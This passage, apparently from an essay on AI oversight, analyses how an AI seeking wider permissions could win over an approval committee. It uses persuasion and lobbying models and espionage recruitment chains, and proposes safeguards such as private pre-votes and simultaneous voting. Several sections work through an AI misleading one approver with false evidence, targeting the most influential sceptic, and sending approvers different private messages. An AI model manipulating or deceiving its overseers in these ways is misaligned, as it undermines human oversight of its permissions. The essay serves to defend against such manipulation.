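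The sponsor may do better if members aren't sure who already supports the project. In the earlier example, the project has a 0.4 chance of being good for each member and a 0.3 chance of being good for both. Amara's approval raises Ben's chance to 0.75, well above the 0.5 he needs to follow her. The sponsor can exploit that margin by secretly choosing, with equal probability, to give the report to Amara alone, to Ben alone, or to nobody. The sponsor asks anyone who doesn't receive it to approve.

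When Ben receives no report, either Amara has read it and approved, or nobody has read it. Across both cases, his chance of gaining if the project goes through is exactly 0.5, so he is just willing to approve. The project passes every time nobody reads the report and 40% of the time when somebody does, or 60% overall.

This works only if they don't talk before the vote. If Ben and Amara discover that neither has read the report, both will refuse, and the sponsor has to go back to the method that succeeds 40% of the time. In a real company, no sponsor would need to create this uncertainty deliberately, because it arises whenever approvers sign the same form and nobody records which of them examined the evidence.

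Strict rules do better in other models. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, summarizes work by Alonso and Câmara and by Bardhi and Guo on committees whose members have only the sponsor's information. If members' preferences are sufficiently aligned, they do better under unanimity than under any other majority rule, because the sponsor must provide enough evidence to satisfy the most demanding member. Bardhi and Guo find that this holds when everyone sees the same evidence, but not necessarily when the sponsor can tell members different things. So Chiara's high standards protect the whole committee if the system shows her everything it shows Amara, but much less if she gets only Amara's account.

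In Akkar's model, a lobbyist runs a public test of a policy, members can then investigate privately, which takes effort, and they all vote at once. The best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone. The lobbyist knows she will investigate if the test leaves her unsure, so he gives her enough evidence to satisfy her. At that level of certainty, nobody on any committee would investigate further, so adding voters adds no scrutiny. No other simultaneous vote is better at passing good policies or blocking bad ones, and none requires less effort from members.

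### When the first reader is misled

All these results assume that the sponsor's evidence is genuine. Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor can withhold the report but can't falsify it, and whoever reads it learns whether the proposal serves her interests. Ben is therefore right to treat Amara's approval as good news.

Suppose instead that an AI can convince Amara that the permissions would turn out well even when they wouldn't. If it always succeeds, she always approves, so her approval gives Ben no information. His real chance of gaining is still 0.4, but he follows the same rule as before and acts as if it were 0.75. The project now passes every time, up from 40%, and is bad for Ben in 60% of cases. His expected result per proposal falls from a gain of 0.2 with an honest sponsor to a loss of 0.2.

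The AI might also deceive Amara only some of the time. With these numbers, Ben should keep following her as long as the AI misleads her in fewer than half of the cases she should refuse. At exactly half, she approves 70% of proposals and half of those are bad for him, so on average he gains nothing by following her. Following a colleague who is sometimes fooled can therefore be reasonable, but neither Ben nor Amara can observe how often she is fooled.

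Misleading evidence also reverses one of the model's more reassuring results. Caillaud and Tirole find that members with the same prospects never gain by stopping the sponsor from communicating with one of them, because additional genuine information helps the committee. But in the example where the AI always misleads Amara, the two approvers would have been better off if neither had heard from it, because they would have refused and lost nothing.

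Schnakenberg, in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In his model, an expert has private information about a proposal and tries to persuade voters with "cheap talk", meaning claims she can make freely and without proof. She can sometimes get her way even when all or most of the voters would do better on average if she told them nothing.

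Caillaud and Tirole's model therefore fits the committee better if Amara ran the safety tests herself or read the raw logs, because she is then close to the reader in their model. If she instead read the system's explanation of the logs, she is closer to one of Schnakenberg's voters, and Ben would be wrong to give her approval as much weight.

### Whom to convince first

Starting with the person who is easiest to persuade may fail, because that person's support may not persuade anyone else. Suppose all three approvers must agree, and their chances of gaining from the proposal are 0.8 for Amara, 0.45 for Ben and 0.3 for Chiara. Suppose also that whatever is good for a more sceptical member is good for a less sceptical one. If Amara reads the report and approves, Chiara's chance rises only to 0.3 divided by 0.8, or 0.375, and she still refuses. If Ben reads it and approves instead, Chiara's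 chance rises to 0.67 and she agrees. Amara also agrees, since anything good for Ben is good for her.

An honest sponsor would therefore go to Ben and succeed 45% of the time, compared with 30% for going straight to Chiara. Caillaud and Tirole call the person in Ben's position the *informational pivot*, meaning the most favourable member whose approval would still persuade the last person whose vote the sponsor needs. Here that last person is Chiara, although Ben also started out as an opponent.

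If Amara's initial chance had been 0.55, her approval would have been enough for Chiara, and the project would have passed 55% of the time. Because she is more enthusiastic than that, the project's chance of passing is ten percentage points lower. If her initial chance were above 0.9, she would be a champion who approves without reading, and the others would learn nothing from her support.

Political scientists found the same limit when they asked why interest groups so often lobby legislators who already agree with them. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, shows that if access to legislators is costly, a group does better to give its allies information that helps them persuade less sympathetic colleagues. This leaves legislators worse off on average.

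Awad (2020), in *Persuasive lobbying with allied legislators*, finds that interest groups may work through allies even when they can talk to any legislator for free, because a friendly legislator can make a policy look better than an openly biased group can. A legislator whose views are closer to the group's is more willing to endorse its policy, but if her views are too close, she can't persuade a majority of her peers. A well-chosen intermediary also lets the group avoid disclosing everything it knows. Awad notes that competition forces groups to use more moderate intermediaries, which leaves each group with less influence than it would have alone. A committee deciding on an AI's permissions might get some of the same benefit by also hearing from someone with a strong reason to argue against them.

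*Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) combines the two requirements, so that a useful contact must be both persuadable and persuasive. The value of private access to an ordinary member rises as her views get closer to the group's, up to a point, and then drops to zero. Less reliable information narrows the range of members worth approaching but makes access to those within it more valuable. If the same holds for an AI whose claims people have begun to doubt, fewer approvers would be worth persuading, but the AI would gain more from persuading each of them.

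The pattern changes for the person who decides whether a proposal reaches a vote. If her views are far from everyone else's, she won't trust a colleague's endorsement, and the group has to persuade her directly. On Amara's committee, this person might be whoever sets the agenda, even if their vote counts no more than anyone else's. Awad and Minaudier also find that stricter voting rules can make a connection either more or less valuable, so requiring more votes doesn't reliably make converts less useful.

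Deadlines also affect the choice of whom to contact, according to *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (2022). More pressure to finish quickly can make the process longer, and a longer process doesn't always lead to a better-informed decision.

This work suggests that an AI seeking the committee's approval would often do best to convince Ben, the head of security, before Amara, the manager who already likes the system. The experiments on speakers who argue against expectation support the same conclusion, but the models don't depend on any psychology. In them, Ben's approval carries more weight simply because he would have refused more of the bad proposals. He is also harder to win over, so an AI that can reach only the people who use it might have to settle for Amara.

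People who choose an advocate don't always think this way. In six experiments, persuaders who needed someone to speak to a target on their behalf preferred a few intermediaries with extreme views in their favour to a larger number with milder views. Two more experiments suggested that this was because people expected the more extreme supporters to put in more effort and argue more intensely. In two others, the preference depended on whether people thought the job required effort.

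These results show whom persuaders choose, but those choices may not be the most effective. Preferring strong supporters as intermediaries isn't necessarily a mistake. In the models, a member endorses a project just by approving it, while a real convert has to write the proposal, answer objections and bring the subject up again after a bad meeting. A mild supporter might be more credible but never do this work. By contrast, when people had to choose targets within the deciding group, they preferred more members with milder views to fewer with extreme ones, even when that choice would make their effort fail. It is unclear whether an AI would choose like these people or like the lobbyists in the models.

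### Who talks to whom

Approvers might protect themselves by comparing what the persuader has told each of them. In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) show that a little comparison can help, but slightly more can undo the benefit.

In their example, a company is promoting new software to nine potential clients and needs five of them to adopt it. The clients think there is a one in three chance that the software is good, and each will adopt it if that chance reaches one half. The company sends each client a private message recommending that they adopt or reject it. The clients know how the company decides what to send, but not what it has sent to clients they aren't connected to.

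If the software is good, the company tells every client to adopt it. If it is bad, the company can still mislead each client half the time. A client told to adopt then knows that the software is equally likely to be good or bad, which is just enough to persuade them. With nine clients, the company can mislead 4.5 on average when the software is bad. It needs only five at a time, so it misleads five chosen at random 90% of the time and tells everyone to reject the rest of the time. The software has a one in three chance of being good, so the company's overall probability of success is 14/15.

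The result changes when clients can see the messages their contacts receive.

| Who sees whose messages | Number of links | Company's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody sees anyone else's | 0 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs, with one client left out | 4 | 8/9 (89%) |
| A circle, with each client linked to two others | 9 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone sees everyone's | 36 | 2/3 (67%) |

Both clients in a pair see the same two messages and make the same decision, so the company must mislead both or neither. It can mislead exactly five clients by misleading two pairs and the unpaired client, but it can mislead the unpaired client only half the time. Otherwise it has to mislead three pairs, which is one client more than it needs. Its best plan for bad software is to mislead five clients half the time, six clients a third of the time and nobody the rest of the time.

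In the circle, each client sees three messages, but never the same three as a neighbour. The company can again persuade one neighbour without persuading the next, and its chance returns to 14/15 even though the clients share more than twice as much as they did in pairs. Kerman and colleagues prove similar results for larger networks, including ones shaped like a company hierarchy, where certain extra links help the sender and make the receivers less likely to choose correctly.

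When all nine clients see everything, the company can no longer choose whom to mislead and has to mislead all of them or none. Full sharing removes the advantage of private messages, but in half of the cases the same message still misleads every client, and the bad software gets through.

The example extends to three approvers with the same starting beliefs. If two approvals are enough, an AI that messages the approvers privately can get its proposal through with probability 5/6, which falls to 2/3 if the approvers share all their messages with each other. If all three must approve, the probability is 2/3 whether they share or not, because the AI has to mislead all three at once and gains nothing by telling them different things.

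## How intelligence services use one recruit to reach others

The lobbying models describe what a calculating persuader should do. Intelligence services have long experience of recruiting people inside guarded organisations, and they sometimes reach the second person through the first. Court cases and released files show how such chains begin, who refuses to join, and how investigators find them. Unlike the members of a spy ring, Amara isn't conspiring with anybody, so this history is a better guide to some parts of her committee's problem than to others.

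### The recruitment cycle and the access agent

The CIA describes recruitment as a cycle, which Burkett (2013) breaks into six steps in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. A case officer, the intelligence officer who finds and manages sources, first spots somebody who could supply information that analysts or policymakers want. The officer then assesses whether that person really has access to it, what might move them to help, and whether they are suited to secret work. In the third step, developing, the officer builds a relationship and sees how the person responds to small requests for information. Only after this does the officer recruit the person, who is then called the "agent". The fifth step is training and handling the agent, with regular meetings, tasks and debriefings. Finally, the officer passes the agent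 to a colleague or breaks off contact.

Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, reduces the recruitment cycle to five stages and lists the ethical problems at each, from treating people as means when an officer spots them to keeping promises when the relationship ends. One problem throughout the middle stages is that the officer has to keep up a friendship that isn't what it seems.

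An *access agent* is a person whom an intelligence service uses to identify, meet or assess possible recruits. Official definitions vary. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for American military staff, includes a broad definition that covers anyone who helps a service learn about a target it can't otherwise reach. A narrower definition, from a US Air Force manual, describes an agent who knows a foreign intelligence officer and can introduce a second agent to recruit that officer. The glossary also quotes the political scientist Roy Godson, who gives examples such as secretaries, chauffeurs, interpreters and neighbours, all of whom can report on a target's tastes and behaviour.

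Petkus places access agents at the assessment stage, alongside databases and surveillance. According to Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, recruitment is often the hardest part of espionage because the officer and the target start out as strangers. Access agents are valuable partly because they already know the target, as a chauffeur does after years in the same car.

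However, an access agent needn't persuade anyone. A chauffeur can mention that his employer is short of money and leave the persuading to the officer. Amara, the first convert, knows what worries Ben and already has his trust, but she also makes the argument herself.

### Two accounts of why people agree

The traditional account of why people spy lists four motives: money, ideology, compromise (usually blackmail) and ego. Western officers remember them as MICE, although the acronym may have come from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Petkus traces the KGB claim to the writer Leo D. Carl but regards the acronym's origin as uncertain.

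Burkett thinks the framework has outlived its usefulness. It leads officers to look for weaknesses they can exploit and to worry about how much control they have. An officer who assumes that a committed agent came for the money may make the agent feel like hired help. CIA training discourages blackmail, which works badly because a coerced agent is resentful and does just enough to avoid punishment. The CIA's wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, told its trainees in capital letters not to try to buy people, but that warning lost much of its force during the Cold War.

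His alternative comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who identified six influences on whether people comply with a request. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, and want what is scarce. They also try to stay consistent with what they have said and done, agree more readily with people they like, and follow the example of others, which Cialdini calls social proof.

Burkett applies the list to well-known spies. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953 to support a wife and a mistress, so on the older account he spied for money. Burkett adds that Popov's case officer reminded him of his older brother, helped him look competent at work, and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information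 once, for $50,000. The KGB officer Victor Cherkashin made no threats, told Ames that protecting him was the embassy's main concern, and turned the sale into nine years of spying.

These readings are plausible, but Burkett already knew how each case had turned out, and six influences this broad could probably explain most close working relationships. Cialdini's principles rest on experiments, but Burkett claims they make a better basis for recruiting spies without comparing officers who used them with officers who used the other framework.

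Social proof is the hardest of the six for a service to use. Burkett remarks that it can't have its agents line up outside like customers at a fashionable nightclub. Secrecy keeps most agents from meeting, so the officer can only tell a nervous recruit about other people who made the same choice. Chiara would see Ben change his mind in front of her, so she wouldn't have to rely on someone else's account.

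### Philby and his friends

Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross all studied at Cambridge. They passed information to the Soviet Union from the 1930s until at least the 1950s, according to Reuters' *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025). Philby was the first. In a partial confession summarised in Tribune Online's *UK secret files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released*, he recalled meeting a man called "Otto" in 1934. This was Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer whom Philby met through his first wife's circle.

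The historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin described what followed in *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999). Deutsch wanted the names of other promising young communists from Cambridge, and Philby suggested Maclean and Burgess. Philby later admitted, in a conversation reported by The Independent, that he had approached Maclean himself. On Soviet instructions, Maclean then pretended to have given up communism. Burgess refused to believe it, and Deutsch recruited him partly because he had guessed too much. Burgess later introduced Blunt, who helped pick out Cairncross. Cairncross spied from 1936 to 1951, according to *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025).

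Philby's friends already believed in communism, and many people on the left then saw the Soviet Union as the strongest opponent of fascism, so he didn't have to change Maclean's politics. He offered his friends a way to act on their beliefs, and he could tell Deutsch which of his contemporaries were sincere. The Cambridge chain is therefore better evidence of how well a friend can select recruits than of how well he can persuade them.

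They also helped one another into positions of trust. In 1940 Burgess, who was working for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, helped Philby get a job there. The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed with Lessons for Today* explains that all five passed vetting because MI5, the domestic security service, had little or nothing incriminating about them in its records. Britain began actively investigating candidates' backgrounds only after the spies were exposed.

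At least one family friend, Flora Solomon, turned Philby down when he tried to recruit her in the 1930s, but she didn't tell the authorities for more than twenty years. During that time Philby helped to warn Maclean that investigators were closing in, and Maclean and Burgess fled to the Soviet Union in 1951. Philby then came under suspicion. According to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, the 89-page transcript of his interrogation shows that he often had no answer, but he didn't confess.

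Solomon provided the proof in 1962. In January 1963 MI6 sent Nicholas Elliott, an old friend of Philby's, to confront him in Beirut, where Philby partly confessed before fleeing to Moscow soon afterwards. Michael Straight, an American whom Blunt had recruited at Cambridge, told the FBI about Blunt in 1963, and Blunt confessed the next year. In both cases the decisive witness was someone the spy had once trusted enough to try to recruit.

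### The Army ring in West Germany

*Clyde Conrad arrested for espionage, August 23, 1988* (Quinn, 2013), a US Army account, describes Zoltan Szabo, an American sergeant of Hungarian descent who had been selling military secrets to Hungary since 1971. When Szabo retired, he needed someone who still had access to the documents. In 1975 he asked Clyde Conrad, a sergeant who worked under him at the 8th Infantry Division, whether he wanted to earn some extra money. He made no attempt to win Conrad over to Hungary's cause. Conrad had a wife, three children and an Army salary that didn't quite cover the bills. He could also get into a vault of classified papers, and he had the keys to a photocopier. As Conrad's boss, Szabo was well placed to know all this.

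Conrad accepted, and over the next thirteen years he recruited other soldiers in the same way, choosing low-paid men and women and promising them large sums. One was Roderick Ramsay, who worked under him and in turn recruited two more sergeants, Jeffrey Rondeau and Jeffrey Gregory. Gregory later admitted filling a military flight bag with 20 pounds of classified documents, according to ClearanceJobs' *Failed Polygraph Exposed U.S. Army and NATO War Plans Exchanged for Pot* (2022).

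When Conrad retired, he faced the same problem as Szabo. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that he was believed to have recruited one soldier after leaving the Army and paid him a five-figure sum. Another recruit, Kelly Therese Warren, served at the division's headquarters from 1986 to 1988 and helped maintain the supply of documents.

Some of the soldiers Conrad approached refused. Quinn doesn't say how many, but writes that none of them reported him. They may have liked him, feared trouble for themselves, or thought that saying no was enough. Because they didn't report him, Conrad could try somebody else after a refusal.

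About four years after Conrad started spying, the CIA learned that Moscow had American war plans. Army investigators didn't identify him until 1986, after they drew up a profile of the likely spy. His take-home pay was $764 a month and his wife had no job, yet he had two new cars and was depositing large sums in several banks. The Los Angeles Times article *2nd Ex-GI's Aid Called Key to Spy Case Break* repeats a West German newspaper's claim that information from another former soldier cracked the case. Both accounts could be true, since a profile can identify a suspect without providing enough evidence to convict him.

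German police arrested Conrad in August 1988, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 1990. Investigators then followed the chain from one recruit to the next. Ramsay named Gregory, who reportedly failed a lie-detector test and confessed.

### John Walker's friend and family

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 to volunteer as a spy, and sold secrets for more than seventeen years (FBI Studies, 2015). He recruited Jerry Whitworth, a close friend who held similar communications jobs, because he knew he would lose his own access when he left the Navy. Whitworth began spying in 1974, two years before Walker retired. Walker's brother Arthur, a retired naval officer, joined in 1981, and John urged him to find work with a defence contractor (Los Angeles Times, *The 'Walker Family Spy Ring'*). John then recruited his son Michael,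 a sailor who stole documents from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*.

The ring's members may not all have known who was buying the documents. John testified at Whitworth's trial that he had never told Whitworth about the Soviet Union and had suggested that the documents went to allied countries or private intelligence agencies. Arthur said he had quickly concluded that the buyers were Soviet, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Prosecutors wanted the jury to conclude that the members knew, and the jury convicted Whitworth. If John was telling the truth, Whitworth at least began by relying on a friend's false account of who wanted the documents. Even so, he knew he was selling secrets he had sworn to protect. Money seems to have been the ring's main motive, though Petkus adds that John and Whitworth may have felt that the Navy didn't appreciate them.

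Walker's daughter Laura, an Army communications specialist in 1978 and 1979, refused to join his spy ring. An FBI affidavit cited by the Los Angeles Times (1985) says he had tried to recruit her. In March 1985, she told the FBI that her father had asked her for secrets and codes, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022).

By then her mother had already called the FBI. Barbara Walker, who had divorced John in 1976, had known about the spying almost from the beginning and had gone with him on some of his missions. She told John and Arthur about the call, but John didn't believe her. She didn't know that her son was involved, and later said in a television interview that she would never have reported the spying if she had. The ring may have been exposed because John hadn't told her. Whitworth had also been wavering, and had written anonymously to the FBI's San Francisco office.

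The Navy's checks hadn't caught any of them. The Pentagon renewed Whitworth's top-secret clearance twice during the years when prosecutors said he was spying, according to the newspaper report *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards*. Rules called for a review every five years, but John and Arthur had never had one.

### How often friends and relatives do the recruiting

These rings are famous, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans whom public sources connect with espionage or related crimes, including failed attempts. It uses a database from a research centre that the US Department of Defense set up in response to the Walker case. The table shows how the 207 people whose route is known became involved.

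| When they began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend | Recruited by a relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| All years | 120 | 57 | 22 | 8 |

Well over half of the people in the table volunteered. Friends and relatives recruited 30 people, about one in seven of the total and about a third of those who were recruited. Their share of the recruits was 21% in the first period, 44% in the second and 41% in the third, but each period had only 27 to 33 recruits. Some of the friends, like Whitworth, were also colleagues, but the table has no category for colleagues, so the published totals don't show how many.

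The figures describe how known spies began. They don't measure how often a person says yes when a friend asks, which is the quantity that matters for a committee and is *q* in the simple model of the chain. The 209 spies don't include Laura Walker or the soldiers who turned Conrad down, because they all refused. The table also omits spies who were never caught.

One Taiwanese case includes refusals. According to the Taipei Times (2023), prosecutors said that a man surnamed Lu and his associates had paid seven military officers for reports and training documents and had tried and failed to recruit another 11. That is seven successes in 18 attempts, or 39%. This is one of the few published counts of its kind, but it comes from an indictment, covers one group of recruiters, and may leave out approaches that nobody mentioned to investigators. The officers were also offered money, so the count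 is weak evidence of how they would have responded to an argument.

China has used former military personnel in Taiwan as intermediaries to recruit serving officers. Prosecutors there have indicted 58 people for espionage since 2025, half of them serving or retired members of the armed forces, according to *Retired Intelligence Officer Indicted for Spying for China*, an August 2026 report by TaiwanPlus. That total doesn't show how many of the serving members had been approached by a former comrade.

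Two cases in Taiwan illustrate how one recruit can be used to reach others, one allegedly successful and one not. The Taipei Times (2025) describes the trial of a former air force pilot, who retired in 2008, and a serving controller whom he allegedly recruited for China. In September 2026 prosecutors indicted a retired navy petty officer who had allegedly tried to recruit a retired major general and a serving coast guard official, but failed both times, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Indicts Retired Navy Officer for Allegedly Spying for China*. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense reports in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) that a small number of serving and retired personnel are recruited, usually through money, emotional manipulation or debt, and that some of them then help to build networks.

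Unlike the soldiers around Conrad, some Taiwanese personnel reported what they saw. According to a press release from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024), officers and soldiers reported in July 2023 that a discharged private and others were recruiting for a network. According to another of the ministry's releases (Ministry of National Defense, 2025), a voluntary report that same month exposed a civilian who was persuading personnel to obtain classified information. The ministry has good reason to publicise such successes, and neither release can show how many people said nothing.

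### Where the parallel holds

Inside knowledge of colleagues matters in both settings. Szabo could see that Conrad needed money and had the keys, and Philby knew which of his friends were serious. An outsider can learn some of this from stolen records. In 2014 Chinese hackers took the files of the US Office of Personnel Management. Michelle Van Cleave, a former American counterintelligence chief quoted by Cunliffe, warned that China now had a list of employees' friends and colleagues who might be useful go-betweens. An AI system that could read a company's messages might learn just as much about Ben without Amara's help, though it would still lack her six years of working with him.

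In both settings, a well-placed person can be very useful without being senior. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) notes that in Soviet practice, access often counted for more than a person's title. Conrad, who sold NATO's war plans, was a sergeant. But being well placed to copy documents is different from being well placed to persuade people. Conrad would have been nearly as useful to Hungary if nobody at headquarters had listened to him, whereas Amara is useful to the system only if Ben and Chiara listen to her.

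The people in these cases who most resemble Amara were the honest colleagues who vouched for a spy. Elliott defended Philby for years after 1951, and Philby went on working for MI6 in Beirut while officially employed as a journalist. Quinn records that many of Conrad's supervisors liked and trusted him so much that they pulled strings to keep him in his sensitive post. Like the sincere convert, these people believed what they said, and their good reputations made them more useful to the spies they protected.

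But they were only defending somebody they already liked, and may have needed little persuading. Amara has changed her mind about a proposal and has to explain why to people who disagree.

### Where the parallel breaks down

A spy has to hide what he is doing from nearly everyone, including most of the people he might recruit. Each failed approach creates a witness who may stay dangerous for decades, as Solomon did for Philby. Amara can make her case in front of the whole committee, and if Ben says no, she can come back next week with a better argument. But arguing openly also exposes her case to criticism, because Ben can check her figures and Chiara can object. A soldier whom Conrad approached could hardly ask anyone in the office for a second opinion.

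Intelligence services also have to recruit slowly. The KGB manual treats recruitment as a long process of making acquaintances, watching them and building a relationship before asking for anything. According to Cunliffe, intense surveillance in places such as Moscow slows recruitment further, because officers need some trust in a possible recruit before they can justify the risk of meeting, but meetings are the best way to build that trust. An AI system doesn't face this problem with its overseers, whose job may require them to talk to it every day.

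A recruit must then keep cooperating, sometimes for years, which is why much of the cycle concerns handling agents after they agree. In Herbig's study, 56 of the 209 people spied for five years or more, and Walker and Conrad both spied for well over a decade. The first overseer an AI persuades, by contrast, has to hold her opinion only until the vote, and nobody needs to train her or arrange secret meetings.

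SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a think tank's proposal for American intelligence, claims that AI can now assist at every stage of the cycle, starting with choosing targets, but that algorithms can't replicate the empathy and trust-building that espionage depends on. The persuasion experiments suggest that an AI may not need much of either to change someone's opinion about public policy. They don't show that it could talk somebody into treason, but an AI seeking wider permissions would only have to persuade people to approve them.

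Each recruit can also supply secrets without the others' agreement. When Laura Walker refused, her father lost a possible source, but Whitworth's documents kept arriving. Under a unanimity rule, Chiara's refusal would block the proposal. Walker and Conrad could also choose whom to ask from everyone they knew and avoid anybody who seemed likely to refuse or talk, but Amara has to persuade the people on her committee, however sceptical they are.

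These differences make a committee harder to win over than a spy ring is to build. But a committee is easier to win over in one respect, because its members don't have to commit a crime or lead a double life. Anyone who joined Whitworth had to risk a sentence like the 365 years he received, whereas Ben would be doing his ordinary job. Many people who would never sell a code to a foreign power would approve a respected colleague's proposal. The 39% in Lu's case therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance that Ben follows Amara, and it isn't clear whether the true figure would be higher or lower.

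The committee also has an advantage that investigators in these cases lacked. Philby lied for years about who had recruited him and whom he had approached, and Ramsay named Gregory only after the ring had collapsed. Chiara can ask Ben and Amara who persuaded them, because neither has anything to hide.

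## Rules and habits that keep approvers' judgements separate

Asking who persuaded whom helps only if somebody thinks to ask, so a company can also set rules that make Ben and Chiara form their own judgements before they hear Amara's, and that let them tell afterwards where her arguments came from. Courts, grant panels, drug regulators and security agencies already have such rules, but nobody wrote them for AI systems, and the evidence behind them is uneven. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) want to apply the methods of personnel security to AI systems that organisations trust with access, but they acknowledge that the evidence for many of those methods is limited.

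### Writing a judgement down first

The easiest measure is to have each approver privately record a vote and the reasons for it before anyone discusses the proposal. Each approver then has to look at the evidence before knowing what the others think of it. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's were much harder to sway, even if they expected to throw the sheet away.

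The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, extends this over several rounds. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator circulates their answers and reasons without names, and everyone may then revise. Ben would read Amara's argument without her name on it, which is meant to keep her reputation from influencing him. In a group of three, though, he would probably guess whose it was, and the method doesn't protect against an argument that is persuasive no matter who makes it.

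Panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health follow a similar order. A few assigned reviewers submit written scores before the meeting, the panel discusses the application, and then the members score it privately. In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four mock panels of experienced reviewers score the same applications. After discussion, scores varied less within each panel but more between panels. Agreement after a discussion may therefore result only from the discussion itself, so the earlier scores are worth keeping for comparison.

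The best evidence from real decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve difficult new drugs and devices. Until 2007 the members voted one after another and gave their reasons as they went. Since then they have voted at the same time, and nobody sees the votes or hears the reasons until voting closes. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou compared 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%.

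The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones, which some had been doing. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way. Earlier votes didn't always conflict with an expert's assessment, so only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes.

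Chan and Markou think the change mattered more for its effect on the discussion before the vote. Discussions covered a wider range of topics, members put more of their questions to each other, and speaking time was more equal. Once they accounted for the wider range of topics, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, Chan's explanation is that people who expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote have less motive to argue things out beforehand. Similarly, if Chiara knew she had to vote without seeing Ben's vote, she would have more reason to ask him beforehand what he had checked.

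The decisions also seem to have improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy fell from 6 in 70 before the change to 5 in 145 after it. Among those that began without the FDA's most serious label warning, the share that later received one fell from 14 in 43 to 6 in 68. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But problems had had less time to appear in drugs approved later, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new warnings was statistically clear. They also had no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period.

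Simultaneous voting also doesn't remove the influence of early speakers. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of one FDA device panel that ended in a split vote. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One possible reason is that the first speakers influenced most of the others. If Amara presents the proposal and then speaks first in the discussion, a simultaneous vote at the end won't restore the judgement Ben might have formed alone.

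For the same reason, approvers should write the private record when the proposal arrives, before the lunches, rather than on the morning of the meeting. The record will fail if Amara has been talking about the permissions for weeks before she files anything. It can also make Ben cling to a mistaken refusal, since people are harder to persuade once they have written down a view, whether it is right or wrong.

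A ballot that stays secret forever protects Chiara from her colleagues' displeasure, but then she can't ask Ben why he changed his mind. The FDA's arrangement seems better for approvers, because the votes are private only until everyone has cast one. However, its committee members are outsiders who don't work together every day. Chan and Markou suspect that dissent may have worse consequences for members of a permanent committee, which would make separate voting more valuable there, but their theory doesn't cover the office politics of such committees.

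### Private conversations between approvers

Limits on lobbying are meant to stop Amara from winning Ben over where Chiara can't hear. The American Bar Association's model code sets a strict version for judges, barring them, with narrow exceptions, from hearing one side of a pending case in private. A judge who receives such a message must promptly tell both sides what it said and let them respond. The code does let judges consult each other, as long as they try to avoid learning facts outside the record and they still decide for themselves.

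The provision on consulting other judges would suit approvers well. Amara could tell Ben over lunch how she reads the test results, but if she mentions a result that isn't in the file, one of them would have to add it so Chiara can see it too. Sharing only some of what they hear may not help, since in network models partial sharing can leave a persuader no worse off.

There is little evidence that such limits lead to better decisions. American judges have traditionally told jurors not to discuss a case, even with each other, until they have heard all of it. Arizona relaxed this rule for civil trials in the 1990s, and Valerie Hans and two colleagues randomly assigned trials to allow or forbid early discussion. Judges agreed with the verdicts about equally often in both groups. This slightly weakens the case for banning early discussion. But jurors all hear the same evidence, whereas Amara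 has had weeks of private conversations with one of the interested parties.

A complete ban would prevent useful conversations. Ben and Amara have to talk about the system for other reasons, and Ben may have a question that he would be embarrassed to ask in a meeting. A ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since nobody records conversations over lunch. Colleagues of six years would find it easier to follow a rule requiring them to pass on new facts than to avoid the subject altogether.

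### Saying which parts came from the AI

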